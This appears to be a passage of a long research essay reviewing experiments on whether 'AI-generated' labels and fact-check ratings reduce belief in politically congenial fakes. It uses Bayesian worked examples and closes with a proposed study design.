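Credibility fell most among people who thought climate change was urgent, whose views the speech suited. If people had mainly used the accusation as a pretext for dismissing the speech, credibility should have fallen most among those who disliked it. But those who disagreed with the speech had probably rated the video low anyway, so their ratings had less room to fall. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that people who care about an issue may also be more open to corrections.

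This pattern needs confirming, because three days later the researchers could no longer detect a difference by prior views. On the first day, two groups that had seen identical material also rated the video differently, which suggests that some gaps between groups were due to chance. The experiment also doesn't show how readily people reject unwelcome footage that nobody has called fake. Researchers study that by asking viewers to tell real clips from synthetic ones.

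Even so, the result matters for labels, because an attacker who forges an AI watermark on a genuine recording might get the platform itself to make the accusation. But the fabricated fact-check was a stronger message than a plain "AI-generated" label, since it also included an accusation of deliberate deception.

### Better wording and fuller coverage

Defenders of labels can reply that much of this damage comes from vague wording and patchy coverage, both of which platforms could improve.

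Altay and Gilardi's second experiment supports the point about wording. They told some British and American participants what "AI-generated" meant before showing them the headlines. The label had no detectable effect when it was defined as AI polishing a journalist's article or writing a first draft from the journalist's sources. People believed the headlines less when it was defined as AI choosing the topic and writing the whole article. An undefined label had much the same effect, so readers seem to assume the most extreme use of AI unless told otherwise.

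A label that described how someone had used AI could therefore keep people from doubting a lot of honest work. But the platform would have to know how the person used AI, and a watermark often doesn't show whether AI retouched a photograph or invented the scene. Publishers could describe their own use of AI, but a dishonest publisher could claim to have used it only to sharpen a picture.

Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false content as false, whether a person or an AI made it. This would avoid penalising true stories, but somebody would have to check each claim. Lin and Zhang propose adding to AI labels a notice that nobody has independently verified the information. They didn't test this, and it might further lower belief in accurate posts.

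Labelling more fakes would leave fewer unmarked, though each remaining one might be more convincing. If the platform in the earlier example labelled 90 of its 100 fakes instead of 50, the number of unlabelled fakes would fall from 50 to 10. Only about 1% of unlabelled pictures would then be fake, so viewers would have even better reason to trust them.

Labeling more AI content can't solve the problem of real photographs with false captions. It might even make the problem worse, because the more reliable AI labels become, the more tempting it is to assume that anything not made by AI is true.

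Another option is to mark genuine content too. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* describes earlier experiments by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones more believable. Adding "Verified" labels to true headlines removed that effect. The researchers behind the newer experiment suggest a "Human-made" label might do the same for pictures, and signed records from cameras could support it. Those records would also help answer a politician who calls a real video fake, which a label on synthetic content can't do. But the ten-year-old flood photograph would also qualify for a "Human-made" label, and some viewers would probably take the label as support for the false caption.

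## How far a label should move someone who already agrees

A Democrat who accepts that the walker picture is fake but still thinks Trump is in poor health may be relying on wishful thinking or on earlier evidence. To judge which is more likely, we need to know how far a label should move someone who already agreed with the content, which is often not far.

### One video, two viewers

Suppose a video seems to show a town's mayor taking a bribe. One resident, the believer, was already 90% sure the mayor takes bribes, while another, the sceptic, put the chance at 20%. Both think such a video is six times as likely to turn up for a corrupt mayor as for an honest one.

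Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each resident multiplies their original odds by the strength of the video as evidence, which is six here. If they then see a label identifying the video as AI-made and trust it completely, they divide by six, which returns them to their original odds.

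| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 90% (9 to 1) | 20% (1 to 4) |
| After the video | 98.2% (54 to 1) | 60% (6 to 4) |
| After the label | 90% (9 to 1) | 20% (1 to 4) |
| Drop after the label | 8 points | 40 points |

The sceptic's belief falls about five times as far as the believer's in percentage points, although both residents reasoned correctly and their odds fell by the same factor of six. The interaction between the label and prior belief is +32 points. A researcher could correctly report that the label lowered belief by far fewer points among people who already agreed, but would be wrong to conclude that they had resisted it.

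Confident disbelievers barely move either. Someone who gave the claim a 1% chance would rise to just under 6% after the video and then fall back. Evidence of this strength can move a person by at most 42 percentage points, which happens when they start at 29%.

The same difficulty arises with opinion polls. In a draft of the book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) describes how approval of President George W. Bush rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, from 88% to 98% among Republicans and from 30% to 81% among Democrats. The increase was 10 points among Republicans and 51 among Democrats, but the odds of approval rose by much more similar factors, about 7 and 10 respectively.

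The bribery example assumes that forgers are as likely to target an honest mayor as a corrupt one, so the existence of a fake is no evidence either way. But forgers might favour honest targets, since nobody needs to fake a bribe that a camera has caught. If a fake were twice as likely when the mayor was honest, the label should bring the believer down to 82% and the sceptic to 11%, both below where they started. Forgers might instead pick mayors with bad reputations, some of them deserved. If a fake were twice as likely when the mayor was corrupt, the believer should fall only to 95% and the sceptic to 33%. A viewer who thinks corrupt mayors are more likely to be targeted could therefore reasonably keep a little of a fake's influence.

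### Why a believer may trust the label less

Real labels make mistakes, and the believer has more reason than the sceptic to suspect one.

To see why, suppose a fake video is equally likely to turn up whether the mayor is corrupt or honest. A genuine video can turn up only if the mayor is corrupt, and is then five times as likely to do so as a fake. These assumptions produce the factor of six. Before any label appears, the believer should then think the video 82% likely to be genuine, and the sceptic 50%.

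The video now carries a label of a kind that marks 90% of fakes but also, by mistake, 10% of genuine videos. Both residents know these error rates. After seeing the label, the believer should still give the video a 33% chance of being genuine, while the sceptic should give it only 10%. A survey would find that the believer trusted the label less, even though both residents agree on how often such labels are wrong and neither has let their wishes affect their judgment.

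Belief in the bribe would fall from 98.2% to 93.3% for the believer and from 60% to 28% for the sceptic. The odds again fall by the same factor for both, this time about 3.9. So the believer's prior can justify a smaller drop in percentage points and more doubt about the label, but not ignoring it. To stay at 98.2%, the believer would have to think the platform labels genuine videos at the same rate as fakes.

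Some people may be convinced that a platform has already put AI labels on several genuine videos. They will reasonably expect the next label to be wrong too, and should give it less weight. Two people who started with different political views could therefore end up with different views about labels, and the same label would then lower their odds that a video is genuine by different factors.

Coppock works through a similar case with scientific studies. A group of climate sceptics thinks that only 5% of studies are any good, that a good study would almost never find that the climate is warming, and that bad studies nearly always do. By Bayes' rule, they should give a study that finds warming about a 0.05% chance of being good, and a study that finds no warming about a 51% chance. They are badly wrong about the climate, but their low opinion of the study that finds warming follows from their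 existing beliefs and doesn't require a wish to be right.

### Priors and motives look alike

Many experiments that seem to show motivated reasoning could be detecting people's prior beliefs instead. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this argument about two common designs. In Outcome Switching, everyone reads about the same research method, but some people read that it produced a result their side would like and others read that it produced the opposite. In Party Cues, everyone gets the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it.

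If people think better of the version that suits their politics, researchers usually infer that political motivation affected their reasoning. This inference is valid only if switching versions changes nothing else that affects people's judgement, a condition known as excludability. Tappin and colleagues argue that the designs often violate it. A result that suits someone's politics usually also fits what they already believed about the facts, so switching the result changes both.

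The same three researchers give an example in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020). In a 2013 experiment by Dan Kahan, Americans took a short test of reflective thinking and then judged whether it was valid. Some had read that people who accept climate change tend to score higher, and others had read that climate sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid in the first case, and people on the right in the second. Loyalty could explain this, but someone who has long thought that climate sceptics reason badly also has a non-political reason to doubt a test on which they score higher.

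People reliably judge information more favorably when it suits their politics. Ditto and colleagues (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, combined 51 experiments that gave liberals and conservatives nearly identical information in congenial and uncongenial versions, and found a robust bias on both sides. The cause is disputed, and it is also hard to isolate in experiments that compare AI labels on congenial and uncongenial content, because the posts that suit people's politics are mostly the ones they already found plausible.

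It also matters whether researchers ask people what they think of a label or how much they believe the labelled claim. In a 1987 experiment described by Tappin and colleagues, Ziva Kunda showed people research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research more harshly than others did, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. Likewise, a partisan who says in a survey that an AI label is rubbish may still believe the labelled claim less than before.

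One way around the problem is to measure people's prior beliefs and calculate how far new evidence should move them. In the first study in *Bayesian or biased?*, 501 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two-thirds of the time, and they later rated the statements again. The signal resembles a label with a known error rate. Someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%.

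Tappin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether people who do well on reasoning tests use their skill to defend their party, and found little evidence that they do. High scorers came closer to the calculated answers overall, and they didn't move too far in response to welcome signals while moving too little in response to unwelcome ones.

### A test that cancels the prior

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, designed messages from which an unbiased person could learn nothing, so people's prior beliefs could not explain any greater trust in welcome messages.

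In June 2018, Americans recruited online answered numerical questions on nine political topics, including crime, refugees and climate change. One question gave the murder and manslaughter rate in 2008, before Barack Obama took office, and asked what it was in 2016. Participants gave a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying the true answer was greater, or less, than their guess. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants had to judge which. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

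A participant who guessed 50, for example, believed the truth was as likely to be above 50 as below it. On that belief, True News and Fake News were each as likely to send "greater" as "less", so the message gave no information about which source had sent it. This holds for every participant, however extreme their guess, because the message always refers to that person's own guess.

Among the 987 people who passed the attention checks, those who preferred one of the two main parties thought messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it. The standard error was 0.6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust fell in between. Thaler's estimates imply that the gap grew with partisanship, from about 4 points among people who rated the two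 parties almost equally to about 14 among those who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest. A replication a year later, with new participants, confirmed the main results.

Half of the participants also had a chance to revise their guesses, and they followed the messages more often when those messages favoured their party. Thaler takes this as evidence that participants were giving their real opinions rather than just showing support for their party. He argues that people who only wanted to show support would already have given their preferred answer as their first guess, and would have had no reason to change it further.

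This is good evidence that motives affect whom people trust, though the effect is moderate. A 9-point gap is roughly what one would see if people treated a welcome message as 1.4 times as strong evidence of honesty as an unwelcome one. In the bribery example, the believer and the sceptic differed by 23 points on whether the labelled video was genuine, entirely because of their different priors. The example uses invented error rates, but it shows that ordinary disagreement about the facts could easily have a larger effect than a motive of the size that Thaler found.

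People on social media don't see messages like Thaler's, however. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, devised a test that works with realistic information. Someone who reasons correctly should reach the same conclusion whichever piece of evidence comes first. They showed 1,500 Americans real ballot proposals, each with a reason for or against it and a list of politicians from one party who supported it and politicians from the other who opposed it. If party loyalty distorts how people take in a reason, the politicians' names should matter more when people see them first, but they did not.

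In a second experiment, Little and Nunnari gave people no party information and told them to argue for or against a proposal. Some learned their side before reading about the proposal, and others only afterwards. People arguing for the proposal were more likely to say they would vote for it than people arguing against it, by about 7% among those who learned their side afterwards and nearly 12% among those who learned it before. Taking a side before reading seems to have changed how people handled the information. People may therefore judge a label less fairly when they are using the labelled fake to win an argument than when they are scrolling past it.

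### Groups that move together

If people were strongly motivated to defend their existing views, the same information should move opposing groups by very different amounts, or even push them apart. *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) argues that this rarely happens, and that partisans on both sides change their views in the same direction and by roughly the same amount.

One of the experiments behind the claim used a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%. Coppock and two colleagues gave the article to some of the people in two groups, one of about 1,000 Americans recruited online and one of policy professionals. Republicans started out more supportive of a flat tax than Democrats, by over one point on a seven-point scale in the online group and by about 2.5 points among the professionals. The article raised support in both parties by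 between half a point and one point.

Across many such experiments, Coppock finds that a typical message shifts opinion by around five percentage points, and that a third to a half of the effect remains ten days later. No group in any of the experiments moved in the opposite direction to the message.

An AI label is also information, so this work suggests that believers should take it in much as other people do. It is stronger evidence against the idea that partisans refuse to hear bad news about content they like than against a milder form of motivated reasoning. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of the book by other political scientists, Andrew Little said that motivated reasoning will often weaken the effect of information without reversing it. Coppock agrees that parallel movement doesn't show how people reason, because both Bayesian and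 motivated accounts can fit almost any pattern.

Responses described as similar can still differ in size. In a draft, Coppock gives the example of a message that moves Democrats by three points and Republicans by five, and suggests that such differences are rarely politically significant. A label with the same difference would be 40% less effective on one side. Thaler's and Coppock's results can therefore both be right, because everyone can move toward the evidence even if their motives reduce how far they move.

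Coppock also sets aside group cues, which are signals about which side favours something. John Sides, another critic, asked how often people see political messages without them. A label can act as a group cue if viewers associate the platform that applied it with the other side.

### Two meanings of "most needed"

The claim that labels fail where they are most needed, among viewers who already agree with the content, is true or false depending on how the content affects those viewers.

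If the concern is that fakes change people's minds, it applies mainly to people who don't already believe the claim. The bribery video moved the sceptic from thinking the mayor was probably honest to thinking the mayor was probably corrupt, while the believer thought the mayor was corrupt all along. People who are undecided or mildly sceptical therefore need labels most, and a trusted label has the largest effect on them. Its small effect on believers matters little, because the video had added little to their belief for the label to remove.

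But content can also strengthen a belief or lead someone to act on it. The video cut the believer's doubt from 10% to under 2%. Suppose that either of them, believer or sceptic, would join a crowd outside the mayor's house only if at least 95% sure of the bribes. After watching the video, the believer goes and the sceptic, at 60%, stays at home. A fully trusted label would bring the believer back to 90%, and the error-prone one to 93.3%, so either label would keep the believer at home too. In this case, people who already agreed need the label most, because a drop of a few points can change whether they act.

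A video's effect also depends on how many of its viewers already agree with it. If 900 believers and 100 sceptics watch, it can change the minds of at most 100 people, but it can make as many as 900 confident enough to act.

Thaler's experiment offers some evidence of hardening. Participants were more likely to follow a message that told them to move further from the average guess than one that told them to move towards it, so the messages moved their guesses further apart despite containing no useful information. An AI label would be a poor remedy for this because it is meant to make people disregard the content as evidence, and these participants had moved without any evidence.

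The viewers whom content might harden or mobilise may also have the strongest motives to believe it. The gap in trust was widest among the most committed partisans in Thaler's study, and Little and Nunnari speculate that activists and politicians, who spend the most time arguing, are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

Most label experiments are better suited to detecting whether people change their minds than whether they become more certain of what they already believe. On a five-point scale, a believer might tick "definitely true" at both 98% and 90% confidence, so a label that lowered their confidence from 98% to 90% would seem to have had no effect. To find out whether a label reverses added certainty, researchers would need a scale that separates the nearly certain from the merely confident, or they could ask people what they would be willing to do about the claim.

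## Experiments on labels and politically congenial content

To test directly whether AI labels have less effect when content suits the viewer, researchers need to randomly assign labels to fakes that please some people and displease others, measure whom the fakes please, and ask participants whether the fakes' claims are true. The closest AI-label experiments each lack at least one of these elements. None shows that labels work less well on congenial content, and one suggests that they work better.

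Researchers have come closer to testing how labels affect belief in politically congenial content by studying truth ratings, in which an AI system or a fact-checker judges whether a claim is true. A truth rating works like a harm label, so partisans may respond to it quite differently than to an "AI-generated" label.

### AI labels on adverts and deepfakes

Scott Brennen and his team at New York University tested AI labels on political adverts before the 2024 US election. Brennen describes the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). About a thousand people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Each watched two adverts for invented candidates in invented county races. Some candidates were Republicans, some were Democrats and some had no clear party.

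The adverts carried the label required by Michigan, the label required by Florida, or no label. Florida's is a process label, which discloses the use of generative AI. Michigan's describes the video as "manipulated by technical means" and warns that it shows speech or conduct that never occurred, but doesn't mention AI.

The labels lowered viewers' ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not candidates from the other party. The team had predicted the opposite. Brennen attributes the result to a floor effect, since viewers already gave the other party's candidates low ratings. The Dutch experiment with a false deepfake accusation may have had the same problem.

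The result doesn't show that labels are better at correcting congenial falsehoods, because the team measured what viewers thought of the candidate. The label told viewers that the candidate's own campaign had used AI or manipulated a video. A Democrat could disapprove of that and still believe everything in the advert. The attack adverts show the difference. A label on one of these lowered ratings of the attacker and left ratings of the target unchanged, so viewers seem to have been judging the attacker's conduct. (The target may have had nothing to recover, since without a label viewers rated the two candidates about equally.)

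The difference between the parties could also be partly due to chance. Brennen called the effects "pretty small" and said many viewers hadn't noticed the labels. Each viewer rated two adverts, giving about 2,000 ratings in total. If these were spread evenly over the three kinds of candidate and the three label conditions, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between own-party and other-party candidates only if it was at least about a third of a standard deviation. Most average effects of AI labels, on any outcome, are smaller than that.

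*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) seems from its title to report a similar finding with fakes of a real politician. Its 204 participants, whose average age was under 22, watched 51 short clips of President Joe Biden. In 27 of them, the researchers had used software to make him say things like "Sometimes you have to lie through your teeth to get elected." A caption under each clip read either "actual video" or "Deepfake". After a series of questionnaires, participants saw the statements again and tried to remember how each clip had been labelled. They correctly remembered the labels for 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real clips.

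Most of the fake statements made Biden look extreme or dishonest, so they were congenial to people who disliked him. Tenhundfeld and colleagues report that these people remembered the labels better, and suggest this is because people listen more critically to someone they distrust.

But the evidence for this is thin. It comes from a stepwise regression, a procedure that picks the best predictors from a long list and tends to make them look stronger than they are. When the researchers simply compared people with different views of Biden, they found no statistically significant differences in recall (p = 0.061) or in how well people told deepfakes from real clips (p = 0.169). Republicans and Democrats didn't differ significantly either.

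The regression also controls for how believable people found the fake statements. People who strongly disliked Biden found the statements more believable, and people who found them more believable remembered the labels less well. Disliking Biden may therefore have hurt memory for the labels by making the statements more believable, while helping it in another way, which would explain why the simple comparisons show so little.

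Because every clip had a label, the study can't show how much the labels changed beliefs. Nearly everyone took in the labels, at least when the captions were plain and people were taking a survey. This counts against the explanation that a label might fail because people don't take it in when they like the fake.

### AI labels on news and arguments

A study of written news had a larger sample and a cleaner measure of political fit, though its stories weren't false. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an item at once and asks people to choose one item from each pair. They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts, each with a headline based on a real story. The posts came from Fox News, CBS News, MSNBC or a fictitious outlet called "AI News". Some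 named a human author, some said "Article generated by AI" and some gave no author. Half the participants chose the more trustworthy post in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

The researchers counted Fox as like-minded for Republicans and MSNBC as like-minded for Democrats. People picked posts from a like-minded outlet as the more trustworthy 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an opposing outlet and 41% for "AI News". When a post named a human author instead of AI, people were 11 percentage points more likely to pick it as the more trustworthy and 10 points more likely to pick it to read.

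When a post disclosed that AI had written the article, people still trusted like-minded outlets more, such as MSNBC for Democrats, but they no longer preferred to read them. Of these two outcomes, trust is closer to belief.

On the combination of AI labels and outlet type, Zoizner and colleagues report only that people still trust friendly outlets more than hostile ones. That doesn't show whether the label lowers trust in friendly outlets less. Suppose people trust a friendly outlet 24 points more than a hostile one. If the label lowers trust in each by 11 points, the gap stays at 24. If it lowers trust in the friendly outlet by 5 points and in the hostile one by 15, the gap grows to 34. People would still trust the friendly outlet more in both cases.

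The loss of the reading preference is also uncertain. It comes from an exploratory analysis with probably only about 700 reading choices for each combination of outlet type and author. The change in the preference would therefore have a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, almost as large as the 8-point average advantage of like-minded outlets over "AI News".

Zhao, Zhou and Wang varied the content instead of the outlet. In three experiments with 1,600 people, readers thought less of news labelled "AI-generated" whether or not it was accurate, but the effect was smaller for partisan or conspiratorial stories. Readers were also more willing to engage with and share those stories, even when they believed AI had written them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional content can override doubts about the source.

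The comparison is between kinds of story rather than kinds of reader, so it doesn't isolate the effect in question, though it sounds similar. A story attacking Republicans is congenial to Democrats and infuriating to Republicans, and it could provoke strong reactions in both. To show that political fit weakens a label, the researchers would need to find that the label has a smaller effect on Democrats than on Republicans reading the same story.

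The persuasion experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, in which an AI label made no detectable difference overall, has the opposite limitation. They report results by party, but they chose policies that don't divide the parties much, so a participant's party is a weak indicator of whether the message was congenial.

| Group | AI label compared with no label | AI label compared with human label |
|---|---|---|
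| Democrats | −1.16 points (−3.77 to 1.44) | −2.85 points (−5.53 to −0.16) |
| Republicans | +4.70 points (0.15 to 9.25) | +2.52 points (−1.92 to 6.96) |

A positive number means that the message raised support for the policy more under the AI label. None of these estimates is significant after Gallegos and colleagues correct for the number of tests. In the comparison with no label, the two parties' estimates differ by about 5.9 points, with a rough interval of 0.6 to 11.1. This is only weak evidence that Republicans are more impressed by an "expert AI" than Democrats are, because the researchers looked at five characteristics, each with two comparisons, and one gap of this size among so many isn't surprising.

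With only about 320 Republicans in the sample, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the parties only if the gap was at least about 7.5 points. The messages moved people by less than 10 points on average, so a label could have been far less effective in one party than the other without the researchers noticing.

The data could still be useful because participants rated their support for the policy before they read anything. The preprint uses these ratings as a control. Researchers could also use them to measure how well the text fit each participant's existing view, and check whether the AI label made more difference to people who initially opposed the policy than to those who supported it. They would have to account for supporters having less room to move up a 100-point scale.

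### Truth ratings and political fit

Experiments on truth ratings can measure political fit more precisely because headlines are easy to collect and score. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, asked 356 Americans how good or bad each of 200 political headlines would be for the two parties if it were true, and dropped the headlines that favoured neither. Another 705 people then rated their trust in eight of the remaining headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated their trust in it again.

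The chatbot opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. One version searched left-leaning outlets and argued from a liberal point of view, and the other searched right-leaning outlets and argued from a conservative one. In the first study, 412 people used both versions, and in the second, 293 people chose one.

When the chatbot correctly called a false headline false, average trust fell by 0.78 points in the first study and 0.85 in the second. The chatbot's politics made no detectable difference to these drops. Its politics mattered only in the first study, and only for true headlines that went against the participant's politics. For those headlines, a chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than a moderate one did.

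In the first study, people gave up belief in false headlines that suited their politics about as readily as in ones that didn't. In the second, He and colleagues report that trust fell less when a false headline was congenial, as one would expect if partisans resist unwelcome information. But the published coefficient, taken literally, implies that trust fell less for uncongenial headlines. It is +0.157 for each point of political distance between the headline and the participant, and a positive number means a smaller fall in trust.

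Two of the scales may run in opposite directions, in which case the written description is right. Or the coefficient may be right and reflect a floor effect, since people have little trust to lose in a false story that offends them. Over four points of distance, the coefficient adds up to more than 0.6 points, most of the average drop, so its direction matters. Until someone checks the coding, this result shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

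People could also avoid unwelcome verdicts by choosing which chatbot to ask. Given the choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. This did little harm in the experiment because the researchers told both chatbots to consult fact-checking sites where possible, and both were usually right. It could do more harm if a partisan chatbot were also inaccurate. When a chatbot labeled a true headline false, trust fell by about one point.

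In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) did find that people's response to ChatGPT's assessment of a headline depended on whether the headline came from their own political side. They asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10, and showed about a quarter of them ChatGPT's assessment of each headline. In that group, ratings of own-side headlines rose when ChatGPT assessed them as accurate and fell sharply when it assessed them as inaccurate.

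This analysis doesn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT's verdicts, so a sharp fall for congenial headlines doesn't establish that truth ratings work. ChatGPT didn't assign verdicts at random, and the headlines it called inaccurate may have looked less believable anyway. The analysis also included only people who saw the verdicts, so it doesn't compare their ratings with those of people who saw the same headlines without them.

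Hoq and colleagues also measured political fit in an odd way, classing headlines as left, centre or right and treating centre headlines as the moderates' own side. They found a clear own-side preference only among moderates. But liberals and conservatives also rated centre headlines highest, so the moderates' result may just reflect a preference for centre headlines that all three groups shared.

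### A truth score that seemed to make bias worse

Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* gives the most reason to doubt that AI can correct partisans. In a laboratory in Rome, 76 people judged 30 short news items as true or false. They could earn €5 for a correct answer, which gave them some reason to answer accurately rather than favor their own side. They had already placed themselves on scales for immigration, economic policy, LGBT rights and relations with the EU and NATO, and Manghi matched each item to the relevant scale.

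From this he built an index of how far a person's politics pushed them towards the wrong answer. It is +1 when someone with the strongest possible view sees a false item that supports it or a true item that contradicts it, −1 when that view favours the right answer, and 0 for someone in the middle of the scale.

Everyone went through the same three phases in the same order. In the last one, each item came with a line giving the probability that it was true, according to an unnamed AI. (The scores came from xAI's Grok.)

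| Phase | False items | AI truth score shown? | Wrong answers | Extra wrong answers per unit of the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written by people | No | 18.2% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | Written by AI | No | 16.2% | 1.3 points |
| 3 | Written by AI | Yes | 19.6% | 15.2 points |

People made about as many mistakes with the score as without it, but with it their mistakes followed their politics more closely. The link between political fit and error was 8.9 points stronger in the third phase than in the first (p = 0.022). Participants also rejected more true items in the third phase than in the second, though that change could be due to chance. Manghi suggests that the score made people more suspicious in general and that they directed this suspicion at news they disliked.

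The fixed order makes it hard to tell whether the score caused the result. By the third phase, people had judged 20 items and may have been tired or relying more on instinct. The mix of topics had also changed, with LGBT rights rising from 7% of items in the second phase to 36% in the third. Adjusting for topic barely changes the estimate, but it can't remove every difference between the sets of items.

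The second phase suggests how large such differences might be, because the link between fit and error fell by 5 points even though nothing on the screen had changed since the first phase. That drop could be chance, so the later rise could also be partly chance. Each phase drew on a pool of only 16 items, and the published margins of error account for differences between people but not for which items happened to be in each phase.

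Manghi also tested more directly for motivated reasoning. People looking for a reason to ignore an unwelcome verdict could use a score close to 50% as an excuse. If they did, they would dismiss such scores mainly when the wrong answer suited their politics. He found no sign of this. People made more mistakes when the score was close to 50%, but the increase was no larger when the wrong answer suited their politics.

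This is weak evidence that people weren't being selective. The estimated interaction is −7.8 points per unit of the index, with a standard error of 15.3, so the true figure could be from about −38 to +22. Even a strong tendency to dismiss inconvenient scores would fit those results. Manghi also didn't assign the hesitant scores at random, so they may have gone to the items that were hardest to judge.

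### Two weeks later

All these experiments measured responses within a single session, but Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, tested participants again after two weeks. In February 2019 they showed Americans 15 news headlines, three of them invented. In one false headline, which would please Democrats, the Republican Party's chair insulted Trump in a closed meeting. In another, which would please Republicans, the Democratic Party's chair put winning ahead of the law. The third was about an e-cigarette company.

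Everyone saw a warning that the three stories were made up. Some saw it before the headline and had to click past it, some saw it underneath, and some saw it only after rating the headline's accuracy. Two weeks later, 418 people rated the same headlines again without warnings, as they might see them if someone reposted a flagged story on another platform.

Grady and colleagues found that warnings about false stories worked at first, but after two weeks people believed the stories again, especially the ones that suited their politics. Putting the warning before the headline helped only a little. The researchers describe this return of belief as a sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but forget the reason to doubt it.

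They also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues and found a similar pattern. A warning tag seemed to lower belief most for congenial stories, though the difference was not significant, and a week later belief in those stories was high again. Warnings might therefore affect partisans strongly at first and then wear off.

The study cannshow whether warnings wear off faster when the story is congenial, because no participants went two weeks without a warning. Partisans would believe congenial stories more than uncongenial ones even if they had never been warned, so that gap would reappear even if the warning's effect faded at the same rate for everyone. Participants who saw the warning last rated the stories before seeing it, which gives an unwarned baseline for the first day but not for two weeks later.

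The study could detect a difference of about 0.3 SD between the types of warning, but the effect of political fit on how quickly warnings fade could easily be smaller. It also used only one false story for each party, so a quirk of either headline could affect the result. Even if belief in congenial stories did return faster, forgetting could explain it without any motive to believe them. People who have forgotten the warning have to judge a story by how plausible it sounds, and a story that fits their existing beliefs sounds more plausible.

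### How strong the direct evidence is

There is almost no direct evidence on how AI labels affect belief in congenial claims. The studies above measured opinions of candidates, memory for captions, choices between headlines, and support for policies that don't divide the parties. Their results are consistent with labels being half as effective on congenial content as on other content, equally effective, or more effective. They don't justify confident claims that AI labels fail on partisans who like the content or that labels work equally well on everyone.

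The evidence on truth ratings is better, and it suggests that partisans do lower their ratings of stories they like, at least for a few minutes. It is unclear whether they lower them less than other people do. The return of partisan belief after two weeks seems to me the most plausible sign of a real problem, but we can't draw a firm conclusion without a comparison group.

### An experiment that would settle it

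A decisive experiment would start with pairs of fake videos that are identical except for the politician's party. For example, a mayor takes a bribe in both versions, but is a Republican in one and a Democrat in the other. Any difference in how people respond would then come from the mayor's party. The researchers would need a few dozen such pairs on different subjects, so that the result didn't depend on one story.

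Experiments would also need to separate what people expect from what they want, because a label can reasonably change a confident believer's mind less. They could vary what participants want by changing the mayor's party, since most Democrats would rather see a Republican disgraced. To vary expectations, they could tell some participants before the video that auditors had already questioned the mayor's accounts, and tell others that the auditors had found them in order. Still before the video, everyone would estimate how likely it was that the mayor took bribes. If the label changes beliefs less among people who read about the suspicious accounts, whatever the mayor's party, prior beliefs are affecting the response. If it changes beliefs less when the mayor belongs to the other party, even among people who gave the same initial probability, that suggests that what people want to believe is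 affecting it.

One group would see the videos without labels, another would see them labelled "AI-generated", and a third would read only the background. Because the third group would show what people believe without the video, researchers could compare it with the other two to measure how much of the video's influence the label removes. Participants should answer in probabilities, which the researchers would convert to odds before comparing the two sides. Otherwise, a confident believer's smaller drop in percentage points could look like resistance to the label.

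The sample would have to be large. Suppose the label lowers belief by 0.25 SD for uncongenial videos and 0.15 SD for congenial ones. If each person saw one video, the experiment would need about 12,500 people across the labelled and unlabelled groups combined to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each person saw four, two about each party, about 3,100 would be enough, or fewer if people who believe one video tend to believe the others. Separating motives from expectations would take more people.

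Participants should answer questions about the bribe before questions about whether the video is real, so that thinking about the video's authenticity doesn't make them doubt the bribe. They should answer both sets again two weeks later. If people accept that a congenial video is fake as readily as an uncongenial one but are more likely to keep believing the accusation, a clearer or more trusted label won't help much, and they need evidence about the mayor. If they are less ready to accept that the congenial video is fake, the problem is the label's credibility, which platforms could try to improve.

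## Whether viewers can spot fakes that suit them

Viewers who distrust a label can still judge the content themselves. If people could reliably spot fake videos, it would matter less whether partisans believed a platform's labels. But people judge whether a video is real partly by whether it shows what they expect, and a fake that suits their views usually does.

Appel and Prietzel, in *The detection of political deepfakes*, list three things that can reveal a deepfake. The context may reveal it, for example when the clip appears in a news story about deepfakes. The footage may contain flaws, such as lips that don't match the sound. The person shown may also say something they would be very unlikely to say. Someone who comes across a fake in a feed, with no explanation, can rely only on the flaws and what the person says.

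Looking for flaws can lead to serious mistakes, even though it sounds more objective than guessing what someone would say. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) describes a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of faking a video of high school cheerleaders vaping. The officer who arrested her had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation.

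### Flaws and expectations

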